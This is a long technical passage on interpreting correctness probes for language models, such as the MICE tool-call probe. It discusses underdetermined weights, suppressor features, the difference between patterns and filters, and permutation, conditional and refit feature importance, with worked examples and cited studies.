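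Finding the set of good models used to be impractical for most kinds of model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that researchers can now enumerate or represent this set for decision trees and for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. Rudin expects the set to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the same inputs can have different outcomes. Outcomes are noisy for a probe like MICE, since two tool calls with nearly the same 32 numbers can differ in correctness.

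Rudin argues that a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones, whereas Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complex. If Rudin is right, an engineer may be able to choose a correctness probe with fewer or more readable features with almost no loss of accuracy. That probe would be easier to read, but its weights would be no better determined.

### Evidence from hidden-state probes

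Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how much the weights of 150 probes changed between refits. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B work through questions step by step, and saved the hidden states. They then inserted each state into a run in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. For each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, they trained one probe to predict from the hidden state whether inserting it would produce the correct answer.

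Each probe had five versions, each trained with a different fifth of the questions left out, so any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the versions by the cosine between their weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine for the least similar pair was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, an angle of roughly 34 degrees. Performance varied much less between versions, with a median standard deviation in AUROC of 0.011 across the five folds. At the layers Mehrafarin and Konstas focused on, where this was measured, AUROC averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The probes' patterns, unlike their weights, were almost identical between versions.

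The training states probably vary very little in many directions, even though they far outnumber the 4,096 coordinates. A typical task had 250 questions and, for Llama, about 185 hidden states per question, which left around 12,000 training states after balancing the two labels. But these states come from only 200 training questions, and states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Mehrafarin and Konstas also chose the L2 penalty separately for each version, from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000, so some of the difference between the weights may come from the penalty instead of the questions.

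A low cosine between two probes' weights can also exaggerate how differently the probes behave. In the two-feature example, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) have a cosine of 0.71, but their scores have a correlation of 0.995. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) have a cosine of 0 and a score correlation of 0.98. A study of stability should report both the cosine and the score correlation.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared fitting methods on the same outcome. They gave language models conflicting system and user instructions, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain text, and trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. The fitting problem is the same as for a correctness probe, although the label is different. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used the mean difference, the mean difference corrected for covariance (close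 to the Fisher discriminant), and an L2-penalised logistic regression.

| Method | Best balanced accuracy | Layer where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.81 | 14 |
| Covariance-corrected mean difference | 0.97 | 26 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 |

Averaged over the layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the mean difference and its covariance-corrected version, 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic regression, and 0.296 between the covariance-corrected version and the logistic regression. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the two mean-difference directions were nearly as unrelated as random ones. The cosines were similarly low on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

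Balp-Straffon and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the three probes as equivalent for classification. The mean-difference probe added almost nothing to the balanced accuracy of 0.80 reached by a classifier given only which instructions conflicted, how they were worded and which one was in the system prompt. It also estimates something different from the other two probes, because it ignores covariance by design. Its low cosines mainly show that the choice of method matters.

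The cosine of 0.296 is better evidence of underdetermined weights. Both of those probes were accurate, and according to Sadeghi and Becker the two methods would give the same direction with unlimited data if both classes were normally distributed with the same covariance. But the logistic regression used only 5,000 examples in five folds, so each fit had 4,000 examples for 4,096 coordinates, which left at least 96 dimensions unconstrained by the data. The covariance correction used a λ of 0.000001, about a ten-thousandth of the average variance that Sadeghi and Becker found in a Llama model of the same version and size. The correction was therefore nearly unregularised, while the logistic regression had a penalty. Both settings were reasonable, and a reader who saw only one of the weight vectors could not have known that the other was so different.

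### Checking whether the weights are determined

An analyst with the training data can check this in an afternoon. The steps below go from the cheapest to the most informative.

1. Compute the correlation matrix and the VIFs, using the features exactly as the probe receives them. If there are more features than answers, some directions are free and the VIFs are not defined.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The condition number is the largest divided by the smallest, which is 1.98 / 0.02 = 99 for the pair above. Each small eigenvalue has an eigenvector that lists a trade-off between features, here "more of x₁, less of x₂".
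3. Refit the probe on resampled data, keeping all answers to the same question together. Record the weights, the scores on a fixed set of held-out answers, and the performance.
4. Repeat the fit with the penalty ten times weaker and ten times stronger, and once with the other type of penalty.
5. List the quantities that stayed nearly the same throughout, and interpret only those.

The eigenvalues also show how strongly the penalty affects the fitted weights. For standardised features, the earlier formula for L2 shrinkage, a / (a + λ), applies along each eigenvector, with a = n·k·eigenvalue. With 1,500 answers, k = 0.2 and λ = 2, the penalty leaves 75% of the weight along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.02, but only 13% if the eigenvalue is 0.001. In the second case, the penalty affects the weight much more than the data do, even if the weights look stable.

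If the weights vary in the third step while the held-out scores stay highly correlated, the probe is reliable but its individual weights are not. If the scores vary too, there is too little data to trust even the predictions. The fourth step can reveal what resampling misses. For example, an L1 penalty might replace the even split between A and B with a single large weight.

The predictions are usually still determined, and so are the combined weights of features that move together. In a linear regression on the pair with a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of the sum of the two weights is a tenth of the standard error of their difference. Adding weights makes sense only for standardised features that are positively correlated. For other groups, the spread of their total contribution to the log-odds is a safer measure.

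### What this means for the MICE weights

The MICE probe has 32 features and 1,500 training calls, so it lacks the thousands of free directions that a hidden-state probe would have. Any underdetermination must come from nearly redundant features. The layer similarities are the likely candidates, but Subramani and colleagues did not report the correlations between them. They found that at some layers similarity is slightly higher for correct calls than for incorrect ones. With such a weak signal in each layer, even moderate variance inflation could make the individual coefficients meaningless.

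The standard errors of the weights depend heavily on the missing correlations, as two hypothetical cases show. If neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.8 and form a chain like the one described earlier, the layers in the middle have a VIF of about 4.6. With k = 0.2 and no penalty, the standard error of a standardised coefficient is then 0.12. If the correlation is 0.98 instead, the VIF is about 50 and the standard error is 0.41 log-odds per standard deviation, which would be enough to hide most plausible patterns across layers.

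The penalty would limit this variation by an amount that depends on whether the features were standardised. In the chain with a correlation of 0.98, the least determined trade-offs between layers have eigenvalues of about 0.01. With standardised features and λ = 2, the penalty shrinks the weight along these trade-offs to 60% of its unpenalised value. Without standardisation, if each similarity has a standard deviation of 0.05, the weight shrinks to less than 1%. Neighbouring layers would then receive similar weights almost regardless of the evidence for differences between them.

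Subramani and colleagues could have tested their remark with probes they had already trained. To see how performance depends on the amount of data, they divided the 1,500 calls at random into groups of 25, 50, 75, 100, 300, 500 or 750, trained a probe on each group, and repeated this 100 times. This produced 13,500 logistic regressions, but they reported only the mean and spread of the utility AUC. Saving the 32 coefficients from each fit would have shown whether the weights settle down as the training set grows. A steady utility AUC cannot show this, because very different weights can have the same utility.

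Another of their experiments would have been even more useful. To test how well MICE handles unfamiliar tools, they trained 50 logistic regressions, each leaving out a different one of the 50 programming interfaces. These are refits on grouped data, as in the third step above. Any two fits share almost all their training calls, so their coefficients will look deceptively similar, but the jackknife, a standard correction, allows for the overlap. With 50 groups, the estimated standard error of a coefficient is seven times its standard deviation across the 50 fits.

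Summing the coefficients over bands of layers, such as 1–10, 11–20 and 21–31, would also have helped. If single layers changed sign between fits while the band totals held steady, the individual weights would be underdetermined, but the totals could still be used to test the hypothesis that the later layers matter most. If the individual coefficients kept their signs and sizes across interfaces and penalties, the lack of a pattern would be a real property of the probe that needed an explanation.

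## Features that carry weight without carrying signal

A large coefficient in the MICE probe would not prove that its feature is related to correctness, even if Subramani and colleagues had refitted the probe many times and every coefficient had kept its sign and size. A linear probe has to pick up the signal and cancel the noise mixed in with it, and some features get their weight only because they help cancel that noise.

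### Noise that improves the predictions

Take two features,

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where s tends to be higher for correct answers and d is noise unrelated to s or to correctness. The difference x₁ − x₂ is exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1) or a multiple of them. Any other ratio leaves some of d in the score. The data determine these weights completely, yet x₂ gets as much weight as x₁ although its values are distributed identically for right and wrong answers. Used alone, x₂ would have an AUROC of 0.5.

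Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where d is a heartbeat that reaches both sensors. They point out that nonzero weights on both features show only that at least one of them contains the signal.

In their second example, the feature without signal gets the larger weight, and both weights have the same sign. The two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 on x₁ and a mean of 0 on x₂. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. If the classes are equally common, x₁ alone misclassifies 6.9% of cases, and the two features together misclassify only 1.0%. x₂ has no association with the label, but it adds considerable information when combined with x₁. However, the factor of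 two depends on the units. Per standard deviation, x₁ has the larger weight, about 1.8 compared with 0.8 for x₂.

In both examples x₂ is a suppressor, the kind of feature behind the dispute over the word "important".

### How answer length could become a suppressor

Raw confidence is the product of an answer's token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer even if the model is equally sure of every token. In a hypothetical example where every token has a probability of 0.98, a 5-token answer has a raw confidence of 0.90 and a 30-token answer has 0.55. If correctness depends on the typical token probability and is unrelated to length, a probe that receives the logarithm of raw confidence and the token count can remove the effect of length. In this example, a weight of 4 on log confidence and 0.081 on the token count gives both answers the same score.

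In this example, the coefficient on length is positive because longer answers are more often right than shorter ones with the same raw confidence, although long answers are not more reliable overall. To reach a raw confidence of 0.6, a 5-token answer needs a typical token probability of 0.90, and a 30-token answer needs 0.98.

Martin and Haufe explain suppression using colliders, the term in causal inference for shared effects. Raw confidence is a collider because it depends on both the model's certainty and the answer's length. Two unrelated causes become statistically related once the value of their shared effect is known.

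*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports length bias even in confidence scores that are supposed to adjust for length. It proposes fitting a linear regression of the score on output length and keeping the residual. Correcting a score this way before training a probe on it would also make the probe easier to read. In the first example, regressing x₁ on x₂ leaves a residual of s, and the best weights for a probe trained on that residual and x₂ are (1, 0).

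When length predicts correctness, as in Di Cicco's programming tasks, its coefficient can combine a shortcut with a correction, possibly with opposite signs. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers. A watermark that acts purely as a suppressor can receive high importance even though the classifier has not learned a shortcut. A developer who mistook it for a shortcut and removed it could make the predictions worse.

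MICE has no length feature, but each of its similarity scores compares strings as long as the tool call. If those scores vary with length, some of the layer coefficients could be correcting for length.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights, such as a probe's coefficients, that extracts a signal from the features. A pattern shows how strongly, and with what sign, that signal appears in each feature.

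To derive the pattern, let ŝ = w·x be the probe's score without its constant, and write the features as

x = a·ŝ + ε,

where a is the pattern and ε is the part of the features that is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(x, ŝ) = a·Var(ŝ). Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the features, Cov(x, ŝ) also equals Cov(x)w. Therefore

a = Cov(x)w / Var(ŝ).

Dividing by Var(ŝ) rescales every entry by the same amount, so for a single probe Cov(x)w is enough. In the first example, with σₛ² and σ_d² as the variances of s and d, the two entries are

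- for x₁: (σₛ² + σ_d²) − σ_d² = σₛ²
- for x₂: σ_d² − σ_d² = 0

The score contains no d, so x₂ does not vary with it. The second example also gives zero for x₂. The difference between the class means raises the total variance of x₁ to 3.27, and the weights (1, 2) give a pattern of (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0).

If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, Cov(x) is the identity matrix and the pattern equals the weights. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. Haufe and colleagues compared them in 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 examples and 64 features. The signal made up 10% of the data, a single distractor 60% and other noise 30%. Patterns computed from logistic regressions had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. For the weights, the correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty.

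All three sets of weights had large values in a corner of the square that contained the distractor but no signal. These values were so consistent across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. Penalties helped but did not solve the problem. Sparse weights do not imply that only a few features contain the signal.

Pattern entries depend on the features' units, so an entropy and a BERTScore are not directly comparable. Dividing each entry by its feature's standard deviation puts the entries on one scale, that of correlations with the score. However, noise within a feature lowers its correlation but not its covariance. In the simulation, the features' covariances with the label matched the true pattern about as well as the probe patterns did, but their correlations with the label matched it less well, at 0.87.

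### The pattern of a Fisher discriminant

For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern has a simple form. The weights are w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, the difference between the class means corrected for the covariance within a class. If a share π of the answers is correct, the covariance over all answers is

Cov(x) = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ,

because the distance between the class means adds to the overall spread. Multiplying by w gives

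Cov(x)w = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ] Δμ.

The bracket is a single positive number, so the pattern is proportional to Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to explain why the best direction for detecting a concept need not be the direction along which the classes differ.

An analyst can therefore find this pattern without training a probe, by subtracting each feature's average over wrong answers from its average over right answers. Haufe and colleagues show that this also holds for ordinary least squares, but only approximately for penalised models and logistic regression.

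*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction to model activations and argues for using the mean difference to specify a concept. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the chosen direction moved from the filter towards the pattern.

### Measurements on 150 probes

Mehrafarin and Konstas compared weights, patterns and mean differences for the 150 probes described in the previous section. Each probe is a logistic regression trained to predict whether an inserted hidden state led to the right answer, not whether the model's own answer was right.

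| Vectors compared | Median cosine, Llama 3.1 8B | Median cosine, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Patterns from the least similar pair of refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The identity for the Fisher discriminant seems to carry over almost unchanged to these logistic probes.

The cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 are weaker evidence of noise cancelling than they appear. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on standardised coordinates but converted the weights back to the original units before comparing them. The conversion divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, while the pattern grows with the standard deviation. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 0.1 and 3 and equal standardised weights. The converted weights are proportional to (10, 0.33) and the pattern to (0.1, 3), which gives a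 cosine of 0.07 even though the coordinates share no noise to cancel. A few coordinates with very large variance could also account for much of the 0.99. Comparing the vectors in standardised coordinates would separate these effects of scale from noise cancelling.

### How other importance measures treat suppressors

Other importance measures can have the same problem as weights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for several of them on a problem with one signal feature and one suppressor. The table lists some results for correlated noise.

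| Measure | What it calculates | Importance of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Loss of performance after shuffling the feature | Not zero |
| Partial dependence | Average prediction when every example gets the same value of the feature | Not zero |
| SHAP | Shapley value of a prediction | Not zero, with correlations broken or preserved |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted around one example | Not zero |
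| Counterfactual | Smallest change in the features that reverses the decision | Not zero |
| M-plot | Average prediction among examples that have a given value of the feature | Zero |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of the averages in an M-plot | Zero |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the score | Zero |

With a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, their formulas give a permutation importance of 1.91 for the signal feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. The three measures that give the suppressor zero importance all account for how the features vary together in the data. Doing so doesn't guarantee a zero, since the version of SHAP that preserves correlations still gives the suppressor nonzero importance.

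They did not analyse Gini importance, but Louppe's formula shows that suppressors receive it too. Let s and d each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the answer be correct when s is +1. Let the features be x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Then x₁ is −2, 0 or 2, and reveals the label unless it is 0, which happens half the time. Alone, x₁ provides 0.5 bits about the label and x₂ provides none. Once x₁ is known, x₂ provides the missing 0.5 bits. In the idealised forest each feature comes first half the time, so x₁ has an importance of 0.75 bits and x₂ has 0.25. If the trees instead compare both features at every node, x₁ always comes first and each feature gets 0.5 bits, so x₂, which is pure noise, ranks equal to x₁.

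Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark around their definition of importance and used it to test this on 64-pixel images with unpenalised logistic regressions. They scored each measure by the AUROC with which it separated pixels that contained signal from those that did not. Permutation importance and LIME levelled off at about 0.6, while the pattern and FIRM came close to 1 when the signal was strong. Permutation importance ranked a corner with only the distractor above one with only the signal. But the benchmark treats association with the label as the right answer, so a measure that correctly identifies what the classifier depends on scores poorly by design.

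Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose PatternLocal, a correction for non-linear models, in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It fits a linear approximation to the model around one example, then computes the pattern of that approximation from nearby training data. They illustrate it with the features s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. LIME and gradients assign importance to the third feature, while PatternLocal assigns it almost none.

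On 64 × 64 pixel images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on non-linear tasks. But when shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, two edge-detection filters that ignore the classifier did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings against the known right answers on validation images. A reader of a random forest probe has no such answers to tune with, and may have few training examples near the one being explained.

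Another possible remedy is whitening, which removes the correlations between features before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests several versions of it. The choice of version matters. In the first example, if s and d each have a variance of 1, symmetric whitening turns x₂ into (2d − s)/√5. This feature contains some of the signal, so it gets half as much weight as the transformed x₁. Keeping x₂ as it is and subtracting its effect from x₁ avoids the problem, but requires knowing in advance which feature is the suppressor.

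### Are large weights on noise common?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that these examples exaggerate the danger. They took five minutes of resting brain activity from electrodes implanted in one patient and randomly assigned short stretches of it to two imaginary conditions. They then added an artificial signal to one condition, varying its strength and the number of channels carrying it, from 2 to all 38. Their linear classifiers ranked channels without signal highly only when the signal was weak, and such channels seldom reached the top ten. Testing channels one at a time also produced false positives and missed many weak signals.

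When there are only two standardised features, one containing the signal and the other a pure suppressor, the suppressor never ranks first. In magnitude, its best linear weight equals the other feature's weight multiplied by the correlation between them.

Redundant signal features reverse this result. Suppose ten layer features each equal s + d plus separate noise, an eleventh feature equals d, and all components have the same variance. The ten layers share the weight on s, but the eleventh feature's weight must cancel the d in all of them. Its weight per standard deviation is 5.8 times that of any layer. MICE's 31 layer similarities could contain such a group. The signal in each layer also seems to be weak, the condition under which Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did find false positives. They add that it is hard to know which of their simulated cases a real problem resembles.

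### What a pattern leaves out

A pattern does not show which features the probe relies on. In the first example, the probe depends heavily on x₂, whose pattern entry is zero. If a software change replaced x₂ with unrelated noise of the same variance, the score would contain twice as much noise variance as x₁ alone. An engineer who looked only at the pattern would have no reason to monitor x₂. The engineer could also make the opposite error and assume the probe relies on a feature it ignores. In the earlier example, the identical features A and B have equal pattern entries even if one of them has no weight.

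Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern gives a nonzero entry to every feature correlated with the signal. If hard questions have longer prompts and lead to more wrong answers, prompt length will have a nonzero entry whether or not it causes the errors. They reply that such a feature is related to the outcome, whereas a suppressor is not. This is a fair defence of the pattern as a measure of association, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which of several correlated features to keep.

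A suppressor's zero in the pattern also depends on how well the probe extracts the signal. Suppose a strong penalty leaves the weights at (1, −0.5) instead of (1, −1), and s and d each have a variance of 1. The score is then s + 0.5d and the pattern is (1.5, 0.5), so the noise feature x₂ gets a third as much credit as x₁. The difference between the class means is still zero for x₂. A gap between the pattern and the mean difference therefore suggests that the score contains noise. Haufe and colleagues advise checking a probe's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

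Gjølbye and colleagues use the model's output instead of the true label so that their explanation describes the model and not just the task. The 150 probes show that this choice makes hardly any difference for an accurate linear probe. Another accurate probe with different weights would have nearly the same pattern, so we can learn little about a particular probe from its pattern.

For MICE, an analyst could list the difference in means beside each of the 32 coefficients, with both in standard deviations. With 1,500 calls, of which about 42% are correct, a difference in means has a standard error of about 0.05 standard deviations, so differences below 0.1 are hard to tell from zero. A layer with a clear coefficient but almost no difference in means would be a likely suppressor, and an engineer who dropped it to save computation could make the probe worse. Raw confidence is not a pure suppressor,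 because recalibrated confidence alone scored above the no-information baseline.

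## Checking a reading by shuffling, removing and refitting

A direct way to check whether a probe needs a feature is to take the feature away and measure how much worse the probe performs. An analyst can shuffle the feature's values across all answers, shuffle them only among similar answers, or retrain the probe without the feature. Shuffling tests the existing probe, while refitting tests whether the other features contain the same information. When features are correlated, these tests can disagree sharply, and the probe may not need its top-ranked feature.

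### Shuffling one feature

To calculate permutation importance, the analyst measures the fitted probe's loss on held-out answers, shuffles the values of feature j across those answers, and measures the loss again:

PI(j) = (1/K) Σₖ [ L(probe, feature j shuffled) − L(probe, original data) ].

L can be the error rate, log loss or any other measure that is lower for a better probe. For AUROC or utility AUC, the subtraction is reversed. Averaging over K shuffles reduces the effect of any single shuffle. The answers should be held out because a deep forest has memorised many of its training answers. Shuffling a noise feature that helped it memorise them would raise the training loss, making that feature look important.

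For a logistic regression, this score adds little to the coefficients. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, show that if the log-odds are a sum of separate effects, the mean squared change in them from shuffling one feature is twice the variance of that feature's effect. In a logistic regression this is 2wⱼ²sⱼ², where sⱼ is the feature's standard deviation, so features rank in the same order as by the size of their standardised coefficients. They also point out that when the loss is the error rate, a shuffle matters only if it changes the predicted class. For example, a feature that only moves probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 would get no importance.

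Shuffling also creates inputs that could never occur. Two standardised layer similarities with a correlation of 0.98 typically differ by about 0.2, but by 1.4 after one of them is shuffled. The training data contain no such calls, so the probe was not trained to handle them. A logistic regression extends its straight line, and a forest sends the call to whichever final group its tests lead to. The resulting loss therefore depends partly on how the probe extrapolates.

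Zhu and Apley propose a correction that changes the feature slightly at points near real examples, records how much the output changes, and adds up the changes along paths through the data. The importance is the variance of the resulting curves. In their tests, the rankings agreed closely with those from shuffling when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it extrapolated badly. The method needs no refitting and can be orders of magnitude faster than the usual alternatives. But for a logistic regression it again gives the squared standardised coefficient, so it would be more useful for a forest or a neural network.

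### Shuffling among similar answers

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) showed in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that ordinary shuffling breaks a feature's links with both the label and the other features. The expected score is zero if the feature is independent of both, so a positive score may mean only that the feature is correlated with other features.

Their alternative, conditional permutation importance, shuffles a feature only among examples with similar values of the other features. It tests whether the feature is still related to the label once the others are known. For a forest, the steps are:

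1. Measure each tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag answers.
2. Find every cut-off the tree uses on the features correlated with feature j, and apply each one to the whole dataset. Together the cut-offs form a grid of cells.
3. Shuffle feature j within each cell and measure the accuracy again.
4. Average the loss of accuracy over all the trees.

In the simulations, the grid used every feature whose correlation with feature j was at least 0.2. A logistic regression has no trees to supply a grid, so a common substitute is to predict feature j from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions.

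Conditional shuffling keeps the inputs realistic, but it gives redundant features scores near zero. In the earlier example where B is an exact copy of A, answers with the same value of B also have the same value of A, so shuffling A among them changes nothing. A therefore scores zero even if the probe puts all its weight on it. The score still comes from the fitted probe, but it only measures how much the probe depends on the part of a feature that the others cannot predict. Zhu and Apley object to this kind of shrinkage. They report that Hooker and colleagues call it the compensation effect but still prefer conditional shuffling.

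### Removing a feature and refitting

Refit ablation compares two trained probes on the same held-out answers:

RA(j) = L(probe trained without feature j) − L(probe trained with every feature).

A probe refitted without some features can shift weight to the remaining ones, so refitting measures what information the remaining features lack. It provides little evidence about how the original probe works.

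Refit ablation measures the information that a particular learning algorithm can extract from a particular amount of data. Removing a noisy feature may improve the probe and give a negative score. Removing features may also leave the algorithm with settings that no longer suit the data, and the resulting drop in performance then has little to do with the missing information.

### Treating correlated features as a group

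An analyst can apply all three tests to a group of features, such as the similarities at layers 20 to 31. To shuffle a group, the analyst replaces each answer's values for the whole group with those from another answer. This keeps the correlations within the group but breaks those with features outside it. Conditional shuffling swaps the group's values only between answers that are similar on the outside features, and refit ablation removes the whole group before training.

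Gregorutti and colleagues derived a formula that shows why groups are needed. Suppose p features have a correlation of c with one another, each has a correlation of τ with a target of variance 1, and all the variables are normally distributed. When the predictor is the best possible one, the permutation importance of each feature under squared error is

I = 2 · [ τ / (1 − c + pc) ]².

Each feature's importance falls towards zero as the group grows, although the feature is as strongly related to the target as before. The table uses τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, as in one of their simulations. The other columns follow from the same assumptions.

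| Features in the group | Shuffle one | Shuffle one conditionally | Refit without one | Shuffle the whole group | Refit without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 31 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

With 31 features, every single-feature test gives a score close to zero, although the group explains 95% of the target's variance. The dilution is worse than for Gini importance, which divides a fixed total among copies. The single-feature scores shrink roughly with the square of the group's size, so even their sum, 0.12, is far below the group's importance of 1.90.

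Shuffling the whole group increases error twice as much as refitting without it. The refitted predictor has no useful inputs, so it predicts the average. The original predictor still makes confident predictions, but from another example's values, which adds error. Shuffling therefore overstates how much error would increase if an engineer removed the group and retrained.

The same dilution causes trouble when an engineer removes features one at a time. Gregorutti and colleagues give an example in which two features have a covariance of 0.7 with the target and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features have a covariance of 0.6 with the target. By the formula, each of the two strong features has an importance of 0.27, and each of the four weaker ones has 0.72. Once one strong feature is removed, the importance of the other rises to 0.98, the highest in the set. An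 engineer who kept using the original ranking would discard both strong features first.

They therefore recommend recalculating the importances after every removal. In a simulation with 100 examples and 200 features, six of which were relevant, they reduced a forest to two features. The average validation error was 23% with the original ranking and 4.2% when they updated the ranking after each removal.

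### Why studies of correlated features disagreed

In a simulation by Strobl and colleagues (2008), ordinary shuffling greatly overestimated the importance of correlated features. This seems to be the opposite of dilution, but the two results are compatible because the researchers held different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each feature's correlation with the target, so the coefficients shrink as more features share the signal. Strobl and colleagues fix the coefficients, so features that are correlated with one another become more strongly correlated with the target.

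Their simulation had 12 features. Four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Another four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. If the fitted model were the true linear function, correlated and independent features with coefficients of the same size would get the same shuffling scores, but a forest learns a different function. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) gives calculated correlations with the target of 0.78 for the correlated feature with a coefficient of 0 and only −0.36 for an independent feature with a coefficient of −5. Trees therefore often split first on a feature with no effect of its own, as in the simulation by Fröhlich and colleagues, and shuffling that feature increases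 the forest's error.

Nicodemus and Malley had reported in 2009 that permutation importance was unbiased under correlation and that forests selected uncorrelated features more often. The 2010 paper, co-written by Strobl, repeated the 12-feature simulation to explain why the two accounts differed. When no feature predicted the target, ordinary shuffling gave correlated and independent features almost the same importance, with a median difference below 0.014. When some features did predict it, the correlated ones scored higher. They also appeared more often in the first split of a tree, but over all splits the strong independent features were chosen slightly more often because they had no close substitutes.

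Conditional shuffling lowered the scores of the correlated features but did not recover the true coefficients either. When each split considered three or eight features, strong independent features scored higher than correlated ones with coefficients of the same size, and their scores varied widely. The method was also slow, so Nicodemus and colleagues ran it with 500 observations and 500 trees, rather than the 2,000 observations and 5,000 trees they used for ordinary shuffling. They advise against a third version, which divides each score by its standard error, because it was biased even when no feature predicted the outcome.

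Whether the extra importance is a bias depends on the purpose. In genetics, correlated markers usually lie close together, so Nicodemus and colleagues consider a cluster of high scores useful for finding the region that contains a causal variant. A run of high scores in a correctness probe could similarly point to a band of layers, but it could not show which of those layers the probe needs.

### Refitting MICE without some of its features

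Subramani and colleagues refitted both of their classifiers on four smaller sets of features, for three language models. The table gives the utility AUC on the 750 test calls. "Earlier" and "later" refer to the similarity scores from the first and second halves of the layers.

| Features | Forest, Llama 3 8B | Forest, Llama 3.1 8B | Forest, Llama 3.2 3B | Regression, Llama 3 8B | Regression, Llama 3.1 8B | Regression, Llama 3.2 3B |
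|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| All layers, no confidence | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| Later layers and confidence | 0.143 | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.124 | 0.070 | 0.064 |
| Earlier layers and confidence | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.122 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Confidence only | 0.003 | −0.012 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |

The forest for Llama 3 8B keeps 90% of its utility AUC without raw confidence, its top-ranked feature. Its utility AUC is then 0.129, which is still better than that of the logistic regression with all 32 features or either recalibrated version of confidence. An engineer without access to token probabilities could therefore still build a useful probe.

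Zero is a generous reference point, though, because the no-information baseline here is about 0.104. The full forest improves on that baseline by 0.040 and loses 0.015 of the gain, more than a third, when confidence is removed. The logistic regression improves on it by only 0.021 and loses 0.017, or about 80%, so confidence is much harder to replace in the regression than in the forest.

The models differ even more when confidence is the only feature. The logistic regression scores 0.120, while the forest scores 0.003. Both models get the same information, so the forest must be failing to use it.

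Overfitting is the likely reason. With one continuous feature, a fully grown tree gives a new call the label of whichever training call in its sample has the closest confidence. Each training call appears in about 63% of the samples, so the forest puts about 63% of its weight on the closest call, 23% on the next closest and 9% on the third. If those three calls happen to be correct, the forest returns a probability of about 0.95, even if only half the calls with similar confidence are correct.

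This kind of error lowers the utility AUC sharply. Averaged over all thresholds, a correct call with probability p scores p, and a wrong one scores p + ln(1 − p). At p = 0.95, a correct call scores 0.95 and a wrong one scores −2.05. At the high-risk setting, where a mistake loses 9 credits, the forest scored −0.217, as we would expect from such overconfidence. AUROC does not depend on the scale of the probabilities, so it might have shown a much smaller loss.

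Subramani and colleagues remark that the regression learned how to use confidence but the forest did not. The paper gives only one set of forest settings. Requiring at least 50 training calls in each final group would probably have made the one-feature forest work. Without such a change, its score of 0.003 reflects the algorithm more than the usefulness of confidence.

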